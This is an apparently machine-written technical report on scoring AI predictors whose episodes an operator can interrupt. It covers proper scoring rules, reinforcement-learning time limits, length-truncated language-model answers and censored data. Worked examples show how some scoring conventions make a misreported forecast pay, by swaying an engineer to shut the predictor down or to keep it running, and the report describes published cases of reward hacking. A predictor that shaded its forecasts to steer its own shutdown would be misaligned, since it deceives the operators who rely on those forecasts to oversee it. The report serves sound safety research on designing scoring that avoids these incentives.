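# Interrupted prediction episodes and a predictor's incentives over its own shutdown

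## What does it mean to interrupt a predictor, and how is its accuracy scored?

A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities for events and is trained or judged on how well those probabilities match what happens. Much of the theory of scoring such systems comes from weather forecasting. AI safety researchers are interested in predictors because a machine that only answers questions about the world might be safer than one that acts in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a recent version of this idea, a predictor with "no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about". Shutdown complicates this goal because, when a predictor is scored over a series of forecasts, switching it off partway changes its score, and its forecasts may affect whether people switch it off.

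Every morning at a hypothetical plant, a forecasting system gives the probability that the main cooling pump will fail before the next morning. A shift engineer reads the forecast and may switch the forecasting system off at any time, perhaps to save money or because the forecasts look wrong. At the end of the week, the plant's data team adds up the accuracy scores for the seven forecasts. The figures for this plant are illustrative, and the calculations follow directly from the definitions rather than from published results.

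The engineer is the operator, the person or process that reads the forecasts and can shut the predictor down. The week is an episode, a sequence of forecasts whose losses combine into one total. If the engineer switches the system off at noon on Wednesday, that is an interruption, a decision that ends the episode before the predictor has made all its forecasts or the data team has scored them. The predictor never makes the forecasts for Thursday to Sunday, and if the shutdown also stops the fault log, nobody can score the forecast it made for Wednesday. The scoring convention determines what the data team enters in the total for those days, and conventions differ.

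The operator's stopping rule is how the decision to shut down the predictor depends on what has happened so far, including the forecasts. The rule may ignore the forecasts, as when an engineer switches the system off on Wednesday because its licence expires that day. It may depend on both forecasts and outcomes, as when an engineer gives up after two false alarms. A forecast alone can also end the episode if the engineer switches the system off as soon as a forecast exceeds 0.4, because the plant then brings in human inspectors instead. A forecast can also affect only the probability of shutdown. For example, a high forecast might raise it from 5% to 30%.

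### Scoring a forecast

Let *p* be the reported probability that the pump fails, and let *y* be 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss, which Brier proposed in 1950, is (*p* − *y*)². The logarithmic loss is −ln *p* if the pump fails and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. This is the same as the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the pump fails after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. If it fails after a forecast of exactly zero, the Brier loss is 1 and the logarithmic loss is infinite.

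Papers differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that lower scores are better in most of the more recent literature. Here, every score is a loss, so lower is better.

Suppose the predictor believes that the pump will fail with probability *q*. (For a machine, "believes" is shorthand for the probability that its model of the world assigns.) Its expected Brier loss from reporting *p* is

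*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right contains *p*, and it vanishes at *p* = *q*. For the logarithmic loss the expectation is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), with slope (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

The slope is negative below *q* and positive above it, so the expected loss is again lowest at *q*. Such a loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that no report has a lower expected loss than the believed probability. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the Brier and logarithmic scores as the most popular examples.

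Absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, lacks this property, though it looks as reasonable as squared error. A predictor that believes the probability is 0.2 has an expected absolute error of 0.32 if it reports 0.2, but only 0.20 if it reports 0. A system trained on absolute error would therefore learn to round its forecasts to 0 or 1.

A proper scoring rule also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines propriety in terms of the forecaster's expected score under its own beliefs, so a predictor with a bad model of the pump still maximizes that expected score by reporting what the model implies.

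### Why hard questions cost more

An honest forecaster, who reports *p* = *q*, has an expected Brier loss of *q*(1 − *q*), not zero. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) calls the expected loss of an honest forecast the entropy function, and the extra loss from reporting something else the divergence. For the Brier loss, the divergence is (*p* − *q*)².

| Believed probability of a fault | Expected Brier loss, honest report | Expected logarithmic loss, honest report |
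|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

When the pump is as likely to fail as not, a perfect forecast of 0.50 has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. That is more than twelve times the expected loss of a perfect forecast on a day when the chance of failure is 0.02. The predictor can't remove the extra loss unless it learns something new about the pump. A poor forecast on an easy day can therefore have a lower expected loss than a perfect forecast on a hard day. For example, reporting 0.20 when the right figure is 0.02 gives an expected loss of 0.052.

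New information lowers the expected loss. Suppose a vibration sensor turns every day with a probability of 0.50 into one with a probability of either 0.10 or 0.90. The expected loss from honest forecasts on those days then drops from 0.25 to 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery prove that under any strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected reward is a strictly convex function of its belief, so its expected loss is strictly concave. Splitting one vague belief into sharper ones therefore always lowers the loss on average. But a predictor's total loss can also fall because it faced easier questions, and we can't tell from the total alone which of the two happened.

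Gneiting and Raftery note that scores for two weather forecasting procedures are directly comparable only if both covered exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise, differences in the scores may reflect how predictable the situations were as well as how skilled the procedures were. Meteorologists have tried to correct for this with skill scores, which place a forecaster on a scale where 0 is a reference forecast (usually the long-run frequency of the event) and 1 is a perfect one. Skill scores of this form are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but it may still matter over a week of seven daily forecasts.

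An interruption changes which situations the score covers. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.02 to each day from Monday to Wednesday and, because of a planned load test, 0.50 to each day from Thursday to Sunday. If it reports these probabilities honestly, its expected total Brier loss is about 1.06 over the full week, of which 1.00 comes from the last four days. If the engineer switches it off early on Thursday and the missing days add nothing, the expected loss falls to about 0.06, although the forecasts are equally good in both cases.

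### Two assumptions behind honesty

The two-line proofs above assume that the predictor's report does not change *q* and that the forecast is scored whatever the report is. Both assumptions are about the plant, and no choice of formula guarantees them.

Oesterheld and colleagues state the condition on *q* when they write that proper scoring rules encourage accurate reports "assuming predictions cannot influence outcomes". The condition fails in their example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, because readers decide whether to withdraw their money after reading the forecast. In the plant, a forecast of 0.6 may lead staff to send a mechanic to the pump, which makes the pump less likely to fail. Shutdown can also influence outcomes. Once the forecasting system is off, it no longer issues the morning warnings that bring mechanics to the pump, and faults may become more common. A forecast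 that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called a performative prediction.

The condition on scoring gets much less attention in this literature, and the following argument for it is a derivation from the definitions rather than a published result. Let *a* be the chance that a forecast gets a score at all, and suppose that this chance has nothing to do with the outcome. The expected contribution of the forecast is then

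*a* × [(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)] + (1 − *a*) × (whatever the convention enters for an unscored forecast).

If *a* is a fixed number above zero and the entry does not depend on *p*, the minimum stays at *p* = *q*, so honesty is still best even when the record has random gaps. If *a* varies with *p*, as it does when the log goes down with the system and the engineer reacts to high numbers, then *p* appears in two places in the formula, and the proof no longer shows that honesty is best.

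In an episode, the condition has to cover later forecasts too. Monday's forecast may receive its own score and still determine whether Thursday's forecast receives one. If training minimises the predictor's total loss for the week, Monday's report affects both Monday's loss, through its accuracy, and the loss for the rest of the week, through the engineer's response.

The closest published work is on decision scoring rules, which Oesterheld and colleagues summarise. In this setting, an expert forecasts what would happen under each of several actions, and a decision maker reads the forecasts and picks an action. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that an expert under a proper scoring rule may have reason to mispredict. Forecasts about the actions not taken cannot be checked against an outcome, much like a forecast that an interruption leaves unscored.

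A related problem can arise even when the predictor has no influence on events. Suppose the pump fails with probability 0.2, and half of all faults also knock out the log, so those days go unscored. The fault rate among scored days is then 0.1 out of 0.9, or about 0.11, and reporting 0.11 gives the lowest expected loss. But 0.11 is the probability that the pump fails given that someone records the outcome, not the overall probability that it fails. Data teams have to rule this problem out separately, by making sure that the chance of a score does not depend on the outcome.

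### Three senses of "incentive"

People who worry that a predictor has an incentive to avoid or cause its own shutdown may mean one of three things: that its loss would be lower if the operator acted differently, that training pushes it towards causing the operator to act differently, or that the trained predictor aims to do so. These claims need different evidence, and none of them implies the next.

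Arithmetic shows whether an interruption would lower the predictor's loss. In the week with the load test, if missing days add nothing, the loss would be about 1.00 lower if the engineer switched the system off early on Thursday. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a formal counterpart called value of control. A variable has value of control if the best achievable expected utility would rise if the system could also set that variable. This condition is weak because it doesn't require the system to have any actual influence over the variable. In the paper's example, a recommender system can have value of control over the opinions users held before it showed them anything, which it cannot change. Similarly, the predictor's loss may depend heavily on when the licence expires, even though no forecast changes the expiry date.

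Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive to capture cases where influence is possible. Roughly, a system has this incentive over a variable if its effect on that variable, considered apart from its other effects, changes its expected utility under every optimal policy. They prove that a causal diagram admits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the system's decision through the variable to the utility. Under the licence-expiry rule, no path runs from the forecasts to the shutdown. Under the 0.4 rule, a path runs from the forecast through the shutdown to the total loss, so an incentive is possible. Its size, and whether it favours more shutdown or less, depend on numbers that the diagram doesn't include. The definition also concerns only optimal policies, so it doesn't determine what any particular training run will produce.

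*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides the most useful vocabulary for that step. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour. The paper tests this with a small prediction task in which a deliberately wrong forecast of one quantity makes another quantity easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent left the incentive hidden. When an outer loop repeatedly copied the best-scoring learners over the worst, the learners could come to make the wrong forecast at high rates, predicting a value above 0.5 when the accurate prediction was zero,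 although the loss and the task had not changed.

Bengio and colleagues address this second claim with their main safeguard, consequence-invariant training. As they define it, this training excludes any signal that rewards, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects of its deployed forecasts. That includes choosing between saved versions of a model by their errors after deployment. In the plant, the data team would break the requirement if it kept whichever version had the lowest weekly total while the engineer was acting on the forecasts.

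Krueger and colleagues use "pursued" to describe a predictor's behaviour, which may not show that the predictor aims at shutdown or at staying on. A predictor that reports 0.02 every day will never trigger the engineer's 0.4 rule, but this may be only because the pump is reliable. Krueger and colleagues also warn that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prevent the behaviour from occurring incidentally. Conversely, a network might contain an inner optimiser, a goal-directed process that training produced without rewarding its goal.

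Bengio and colleagues respond to that worry with a separate argument that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss, and that training without feedback from the consequences of predictions does not directly favor them. The argument rests on assumptions about training that they state but have not tested on a working system. It covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it may not cover a single, slightly low forecast that keeps an engineer from shutting the predictor down.

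An experiment on the plant's predictor could help to tell an aim from a habit. If the predictor's inputs describe the stopping rule, the data team could change that description so that low forecasts lead to shutdown instead of high ones, while keeping everything about the pump the same. If the forecasts shifted at once to keep the system running under the new rule, that would be evidence of an aim. If they didn't change, that would fit either a habit left over from training or honest forecasting, and comparing the forecasts with the pump's actual fault rate would help to separate those two.

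## How are interrupted episodes scored in practice?

Few publications discuss an operator who switches off a predictor partway through a series of forecasts. But robotics engineers, language-model developers, forecasting platforms and medical statisticians all have to score sequences that stop early, and they mostly use one of six conventions.

Suppose the data team planned *n* forecasts. The predictor issued *k* of them before the shutdown, and *m* of those have a recorded outcome, with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₘ. The table applies each convention to the week with the load test (honest forecasts of 0.02 for three days, then 0.50 for four). The engineer switches the system off at noon on Thursday, after that day's forecast but before its outcome. The fault log also stops, except under the last convention, which requires the log to continue. Without the interruption, the expected Brier loss would be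 1.06 in total, or 0.15 per day.

| Convention | What goes into the record | Expected entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over completed steps | ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ | 0.06 |
| Mean over completed steps | (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ) / *m* | 0.02 |
| Fixed penalty *c* for each missing step | ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ + (*n* − *m*)*c* | 1.06 if *c* = 0.25; 4.06 if *c* = 1 |
| Deletion of the episode | nothing, if *m* < *n* | none |
| Estimate of the remainder | ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ + estimated loss for the other steps | 1.06 if the estimate is right |
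| Issued forecasts scored when their events resolve | ℓ₁ + … + ℓₖ | 0.31 |

The forecasts are the same in every row. A fill value of 0.25 gives the same total as a correct estimate only because the load test makes the two outcomes equally likely on each missing day.

### Time limits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A loss is simply a negative reward. Developers often cut training episodes short, and Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to count the part that is missing. If the task really does end at step *T*, the agent should maximise the sum

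*R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ + …, up to the reward at step *T*,

where the discount factor *γ* gives later rewards less weight. If the time limit is only a convenience for training, they add *γ*ᵀ*V*, where *V* is the agent's own estimate of the reward it would have collected from the last state onwards. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

The two rules lead to different behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot that could see how much time remained learned to throw itself forward at the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. With bootstrapping, the robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

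Reinforcement learning researchers now distinguish termination, where the task reaches an end state, from truncation, where something outside the task stops the episode. The learner counts future reward as zero after a termination, but uses its estimate of that reward after a truncation. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, gives the example of a racing agent. The agent should plan for exactly the set number of laps if the last lap ends in termination, but drive as if the race would continue if it ends in truncation.

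The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines truncation as the end of an episode due to any condition outside the formal description of the task, which includes an operator's shutdown. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping whenever an episode ends for a reason other than the environment's own rules. But a data team that models the operator as part of the environment could record the same shutdown as a termination, and the remaining forecasts would then count as zero. Zero is a poor result for a robot that earns positive rewards, but the best possible result for a predictor that accumulates losses.

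This problem arises when a human supervisor can interrupt an episode. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) train simulated robots that a supervisor can halt with an emergency stop. A step that triggers the stop earns −1 and ends the run, and every other step earns 0. Under these rewards, treating the stop as a termination would assume no further penalties, whereas treating it as a truncation would add an estimate of the penalties still to come. The penalty alone doesn't teach the task. In their moon-lander example, the supervisor stops any descent that is too fast near the ground, and a method that only avoids stops learned to stay away from the ground.

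The interface that preceded Gymnasium returned a single "done" signal for both termination and truncation, and many programmers treated every ending as a termination. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, checked the top four search results for tutorials on one popular algorithm. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one handled truncation correctly. The interface has returned two separate signals since version 0.26.

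Current libraries mostly distinguish termination from truncation. According to Stable Baselines3's *RL Algorithms*, the library handles time limits correctly by default for algorithms that learn from stored experience, with an option to turn this off. The library has also added the same correction for algorithms that learn only from fresh experience. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for graphics processors, also uses zero after a termination and a supplied estimate after a truncation.

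Mistakes still occur. In January 2026 a contributor to RLlib, another library, reported that one setting made it mark every episode as terminated and so discard the estimate (MatthewCWeston (2026), in *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation*). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between terminated and interrupted episodes the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

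### Answers cut off at a length limit

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning set a maximum length for each answer, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer that reaches the limit stops there, often before stating a result. ByteDance and its university partners describe several ways to score such answers in *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for mathematical reasoning. By default, they penalized cut-off answers, which can punish sound reasoning just for being long. They then tried masking these answers, which removed them from the loss.

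They also designed a softer penalty, which they add to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. For an answer of length *L* it is

- 0 if *L* is at most 16,384 tokens,
- (16,384 − *L*) / 4,096 if *L* is between 16,384 and 20,480,
- −1 beyond that.

The developers measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, as they added one technique after another. The baseline scored 30%. Masking cut-off answers raised this to 36%, a change that encourages more varied answers raised it to 38%, and the soft penalty raised it to 41%. Two further changes brought it to 42% and then 50%. Because the developers added each technique on top of the earlier ones, the gains of six points from masking and three from the soft penalty hold only for this order.

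One of those further changes replaced a mean over steps. The baseline algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and averages the loss over the tokens within each answer before averaging across answers. A token in a long answer therefore counts for less than a token in a short one, so long stretches of gibberish were penalized only lightly. DAPO weights every token equally, which accounts for the rise from 41% to 42%.

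Later experiments have not settled whether deletion or penalties work better. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both of DAPO's methods on an arithmetic puzzle and found neither effective. Masking produced the longest answers, probably because overlong answers were no longer penalized, and the soft penalty produced the shortest. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found that masking every cut-off answer made a coding model improve quickly and then decline. Training was more stable when they masked only a random share of the cut-off answers that were neither wrong nor repetitive. Even then the deletion is partial, because in their formula a masked answer's reward still enters the group average against which the other answers are compared.

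A harsher rule gives zero reward to any answer over the limit, even a correct one. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adopts this rule for its simplicity. But *DLER* (2025) found that at the start of training under a similar rule, all 16 sampled answers earned zero on nearly half of the questions, mainly because they were too long. GRPO compares the rewards of answers to the same question, so these questions provide no training signal. Without a correction for this, one model settled at about 2,000 tokens per answer, although the limit was 4,000.

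Some developers interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer at that point, so that there is still something to score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the Qwen3 and GLM-4.1V models used such interruptions, while Kimi, Magistral and MiniMax-M1 used length penalties. In the paper's own large training run, replacing interruptions with a length penalty did not improve performance. Penalties remain in use, for example in *FLOORA* (2026), a model for drawing floor plans that uses DAPO's soft penalty.

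### Forecasters that give no forecast

A language model can leave a gap in the record by failing to state a probability, even when no operator interrupts it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a forecaster on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the negative Brier loss as its reward. During training, a missing or malformed forecast is assigned a Brier loss of 1.0, the highest possible. In evaluation, it is assigned 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5.

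An honest forecaster's average loss, *q*(1 − *q*), is never more than 0.25, so the evaluation rule gives a missing forecast at least as much loss as an honest one receives on average. The training rule gives it the maximum loss, the same as a completely confident forecast that turns out wrong. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains forecasters on questions about real upcoming events, also uses the maximum loss. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up a forecasting score for each date on which the model updates its forecast, and rewards correct formatting separately.

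Forecasts about real events also can't be scored until the events resolve, and FutureWorld gives its reward only then. The predictor doesn't need to be running at that point, because scoring requires only the stored forecast and a record of what happened. In the plant, the fault log would have to keep running after the engineer switches the predictor off.

A forecast can instead be scored against a market price before its outcome is known. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes using prices rather than outcomes as trading variance for bias. A price is less noisy than a single outcome, but it includes the market's errors. A data team that used estimates to fill in missing losses would face the same trade-off.

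*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) bases its training rewards only on resolved questions. Excluding unresolved questions can distort the sample. A question such as "Will the pump fail before December?" resolves early if the pump fails, but otherwise stays open until December. In October, the only resolved questions of this type are those where the answer was yes. Turtel and colleagues guard against this in their test set by including only questions originally due to close before they assembled the data.

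### Annulled questions and daily averages

Forecasting platforms face the same choices with human forecasters. They may annul a question if its wording proves ambiguous or its premise never comes true, and forecasts on it then normally add nothing to anyone's score. This is deletion applied to a single question, and it does no harm if the annulment is unrelated to either the answer or the forecasts. A conditional question might ask whether the pump would fail if the load test went ahead. If the platform annuls the question when the test is cancelled, the forecaster is left to report the probability of failure given that the test happens.

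The choice between a mean and a sum matters more. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a low mean Brier loss should skip hard questions even when they know the exact probability. For example, someone with a mean loss of 0.16 should avoid every question whose probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Some platforms instead add up the differences between each forecaster's score and the crowd's. This removes one reason to skip questions, but a forecaster who knows nothing about a question can then gain by copying the crowd's average.

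Averaging over time can distort even a single forecast. Sempere and Lawsen report that the scoring rule on the platform Good Judgment Open is not proper, and that a forecaster with correct beliefs can gain by entering a probability much higher than the one they believe. The following small example, derived for this report and not taken from their proof, shows how a daily average can have that effect.

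Suppose a platform asks on Monday whether a pump will fail by the end of Tuesday. The pump has a 20% chance of failing on Monday and, if it survives, a 20% chance of failing on Tuesday, so the probability of a failure is 0.36. The platform averages the daily Brier losses over the days the question stays open, and a failure closes the question. Monday's forecast therefore determines the whole score if the pump fails that day, but only half the score otherwise. With these weights, the Monday forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.28 / 0.60, or about 0.47. If the platform summed the daily losses instead, the best forecast would be 0.36.

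### Censored outcomes

Statisticians have studied missing outcomes most thoroughly in survival analysis, which predicts how long it will take for something to happen, such as a death or a machine failure. An observation is right-censored if the record ends before the event, so that the statistician knows only that the event came later. The usual score for such data is the right-censored log-likelihood. For a case observed until time *z*, it is

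*d* ln *f*(*z*) + (1 − *d*) ln *S*(*z*),

where *d* is 1 if the event happened at *z* and 0 if the record ended there, *f* is the predicted probability density of the event time, and *S*(*z*) is the predicted probability that the event comes after *z*. Higher values are better. A censored case thus earns credit for the probability that the forecaster gave to what the record does show.

In the plant, this is the same as summing over completed days. If the predictor gives the pump a 2% chance of failing each day and the log stops after three days without a fault, the predicted probability of surviving that long is 0.98³, or 0.94. The loss is −ln 0.94, about 0.06, which equals the sum of the logarithmic losses for the three daily forecasts. (This equivalence follows from the definitions when each day's forecast assumes no earlier fault.)

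Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that this score is proper if censoring is independent of the event time once the forecaster's inputs are known. They also show that several common alternatives are not proper in general:

- Time-dependent concordance measures how well the forecasts rank cases by when their events happen. In one constructed example, the true distribution scored 0.541 and a false one 0.749, where higher is better.
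- The survival-CRPS adds up squared errors over time. If every record ends on the same date, a forecaster gets the best score by claiming that the event is certain to have happened by then. In another example, the true distribution had a loss of 3.88 and a false one 1.65.
- The Brier score for censored data gives extra weight to observed cases to make up for those lost to censoring. At a fixed time it is proper if censoring is unrelated to the inputs and the statistician knows the exact chance of censoring. Where censoring did depend on the inputs, the true distribution had a loss of 0.220 and a false one 0.204. The version that averages this score over time has the same weakness.

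Rindt and colleagues' proof for the log-likelihood assumes that censoring times have the same distribution whether the forecast is true or false. This assumption fits a medical study that ends on a date fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover cases where an engineer reads the forecast and then decides when to end the record, because a different forecast could lead to a different censoring time.

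## When can a forecast that sways the shutdown decision earn a lower loss?

Suppose the plant's predictor assigns probability 0.4 to the pump failing today, and it reports *p*. The engineer reads the report and switches the predictor off with probability *p*, using a random draw independent of the pump. If the predictor stays on, it makes one more forecast, whose expected Brier loss is 0.25. The fault log runs long enough to score the first forecast whether or not the predictor is switched off. This example and the figures drawn from it were worked out for this report and are not published results.

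The report affects the total in two ways. It determines the expected loss on the first forecast, which is (*p* − 0.4)² + 0.24, and it sets the chance that a second loss follows. If the scoring convention enters a fill value *c* for the missing second forecast, the expected total is

(*p* − 0.4)² + 0.24 + *pc* + (1 − *p*) × 0.25,

which is lowest at *p* = 0.4 + (0.25 − *c*) / 2. The best report, meaning the one with the lowest expected loss, is therefore honest only if *c* is 0.25.

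| Convention | Best report | Expected entry if honest | Expected entry at best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over completed steps | 0.525 | 0.390 | 0.374 |
| Issued forecasts scored when their events resolve | 0.525 | 0.390 | 0.374 |
| Mean over completed steps | 0.404 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.25, or a correct estimate of the remainder | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 0.025 | 0.790 | 0.649 |
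| Interrupted episode counts as zero | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0 |
| Deletion, with the average taken over the remaining episodes | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

When the data team sums completed losses, a shutdown lowers the predictor's loss by 0.25, and the best report overstates the danger. When a missing forecast counts as a loss of 1, a shutdown raises the predictor's loss by 0.75 compared with carrying on, and the best report is 0.025. The engineer would then read that the pump is almost certainly safe when it has a 40% chance of failing. The predictor's beliefs and the engineer's stopping rule are the same in both cases.

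Keeping the fault log running after the shutdown does not help in this example. It ensures that every forecast the predictor has issued gets a score, but the predictor never issues the second forecast, so the total is the same as under the plain sum.

Counting an interrupted episode as zero has the most extreme result, because a shutdown then also removes the loss on the first forecast. A report of 1 guarantees the shutdown and so a total loss of 0. A data team could apply this rule by accident if it sums the loss over completed steps. When the shutdown stops the log before anyone records the first outcome, as in the week with the load test, that sum is zero for every interrupted episode.

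Scoring by the mean loss seems to give the predictor little incentive to sway the decision, but only because the two forecasts are about equally hard, so a shutdown leaves a mean of 0.24 instead of 0.245. If the second forecast were easy, with an expected loss of 0.02, a shutdown would remove a low loss that brings the mean down. The best report would then be about 0.31.

### How an added constant reverses the incentive

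Many developers prefer rewards to losses, and the obvious conversion is to pay 1 minus the Brier loss for each forecast. In an episode of fixed length *n* this adds *n* to the total and changes nothing else. If an interruption leaves only *m* scored forecasts and the missing ones earn nothing, the total reward is

*m* − (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ) = *n* − [ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ + (*n* − *m*) × 1].

The expression in brackets is the total loss with a fill value of 1. A reward of 1 minus the Brier loss, with nothing for missing steps, is therefore equivalent to assigning the maximum loss to each missing step. In the example, this moves the best report from 0.525 to 0.025. More generally, a reward of *a* minus the loss is equivalent to a fill value of *a*. The choice of *a* makes no difference in episodes of fixed length, but here it determines whether a shutdown lowers or raises the predictor's loss.

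Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's recorded behaviour, have run into this problem. One popular method trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and rewards the learner for actions that pass as the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compares two common ways to turn the discriminator's output *D*, a number between 0 and 1, into a reward. The reward −ln(1 − *D*) is always positive and ln *D* is always negative, while the end of an episode implicitly counts as zero. The learner therefore gains by prolonging the episode under the first formula and by ending it under the second.

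The first case assumes an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and nothing otherwise. A learner can follow the expert until just before the final step, then alternate between wrong and right actions forever, collecting the reward every other step. This beats finishing the task whenever the discount factor is above about 0.618, and developers usually set it close to 1. Negative rewards instead bias the learner towards ending the episode. In simple grid worlds where reaching the goal was the only way to do that, the learner reached it even when the discriminator's output was fixed at 0.5 and so carried no information about the expert. In grid worlds with other ways to end the episode, the negative reward led to poor behaviour.

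*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, includes one that isolates the effect. The learner can move between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The reward for every step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does badly in the first version and well in the second, so a developer who tested it only on the second could mistake the bias for skill.

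Some language-model developers deliberately use a harsh fill value by giving overlong answers zero reward, which has the same structure as a fill value of 1. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes training a reasoning model this way, with the limit cut from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. Training made interruptions rarer. More than 45% of answers hit the limit at first, and over 10% still did after 200 steps. Token efficiency improved by 71%, but performance dropped, most of all on hard mathematics problems, which often need long reasoning. The model controls the interruption directly, through the length of its answer, whereas a predictor would have to influence an operator who reads its forecasts.

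Payment for accuracy can also make one decision worth more to a forecaster than another. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the true chances are 70% and 80% can improve only the forecast for A, and the market pays only for improvements to the forecast about the person hired. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. But the expert can push B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast. Apart from this payment, the expert does not care who is hired, just as the predictor in the example has no stake in shutdown apart from its recorded loss.

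### What deletion selects

If the data team deletes interrupted episodes and divides by the number it keeps, the report with the lowest expected loss in the example is honest. All the episodes have the same expected loss, and the engineer's random draw is independent of the outcome, so deleting some episodes doesn't change the expected average loss.

Interruptions can change the average loss when episodes differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all episodes are easy, with an expected loss of 0.05, and half are hard, with an expected loss of 0.25. The average is then 0.15. If interruptions remove half of the hard episodes and none of the easy ones, two thirds of the remaining episodes are easy, and the average falls to about 0.117 even though the forecasts haven't improved.

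A misreport can lower the average loss if it causes hard episodes to be interrupted and so dropped from the average. Suppose easy episodes are never interrupted, and in a hard episode the engineer shuts the system down with a probability equal to the amount by which the first forecast exceeds the honest figure. Overstating that forecast by about 0.055 minimizes the average loss, reducing it from 0.150 to 0.149. The gain is small because a misreport large enough to remove even one hard episode in eighteen adds loss of its own.

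If *A* is the lowest average loss the predictor can reach, deleting an episode has the same effect on the choice of report as entering a loss of *A* for that whole episode. This is because minimising a ratio whose lowest value is *A* is equivalent to minimising its numerator minus *A* times its denominator. The predictor therefore does better when episodes with an expected loss above *A* are deleted and those with an expected loss below *A* are kept. If all episodes are alike, each one's expected loss equals *A*, so the predictor has no reason to prefer deleting or keeping them.

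He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, observed something similar in a real training run. They were training a language model to solve mathematics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of answers were cut off at the start. An answer that was cut off earned zero, like a wrong one. As they point out, the average reward on a question is then a product:

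(chance of finishing in time) × (accuracy of the finished answers).

Training can raise either factor. During the first 100 steps, the gain came mainly from finishing more often, while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply.

They then tried deletion, so that the model would concentrate on accuracy. When they left cut-off answers out of both the loss and the group average used for comparison, finished answers became more accurate, but the share of cut-off answers rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. They call this "a form of reward hacking". With the first factor removed from the objective, nothing in training discouraged the model from exceeding the token limit. Leaving cut-off answers out of the loss but keeping them in the group average gave results in between. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, where few answers were cut off, all three versions were equally accurate,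 so He and colleagues went back to scoring cut-off answers as zero.

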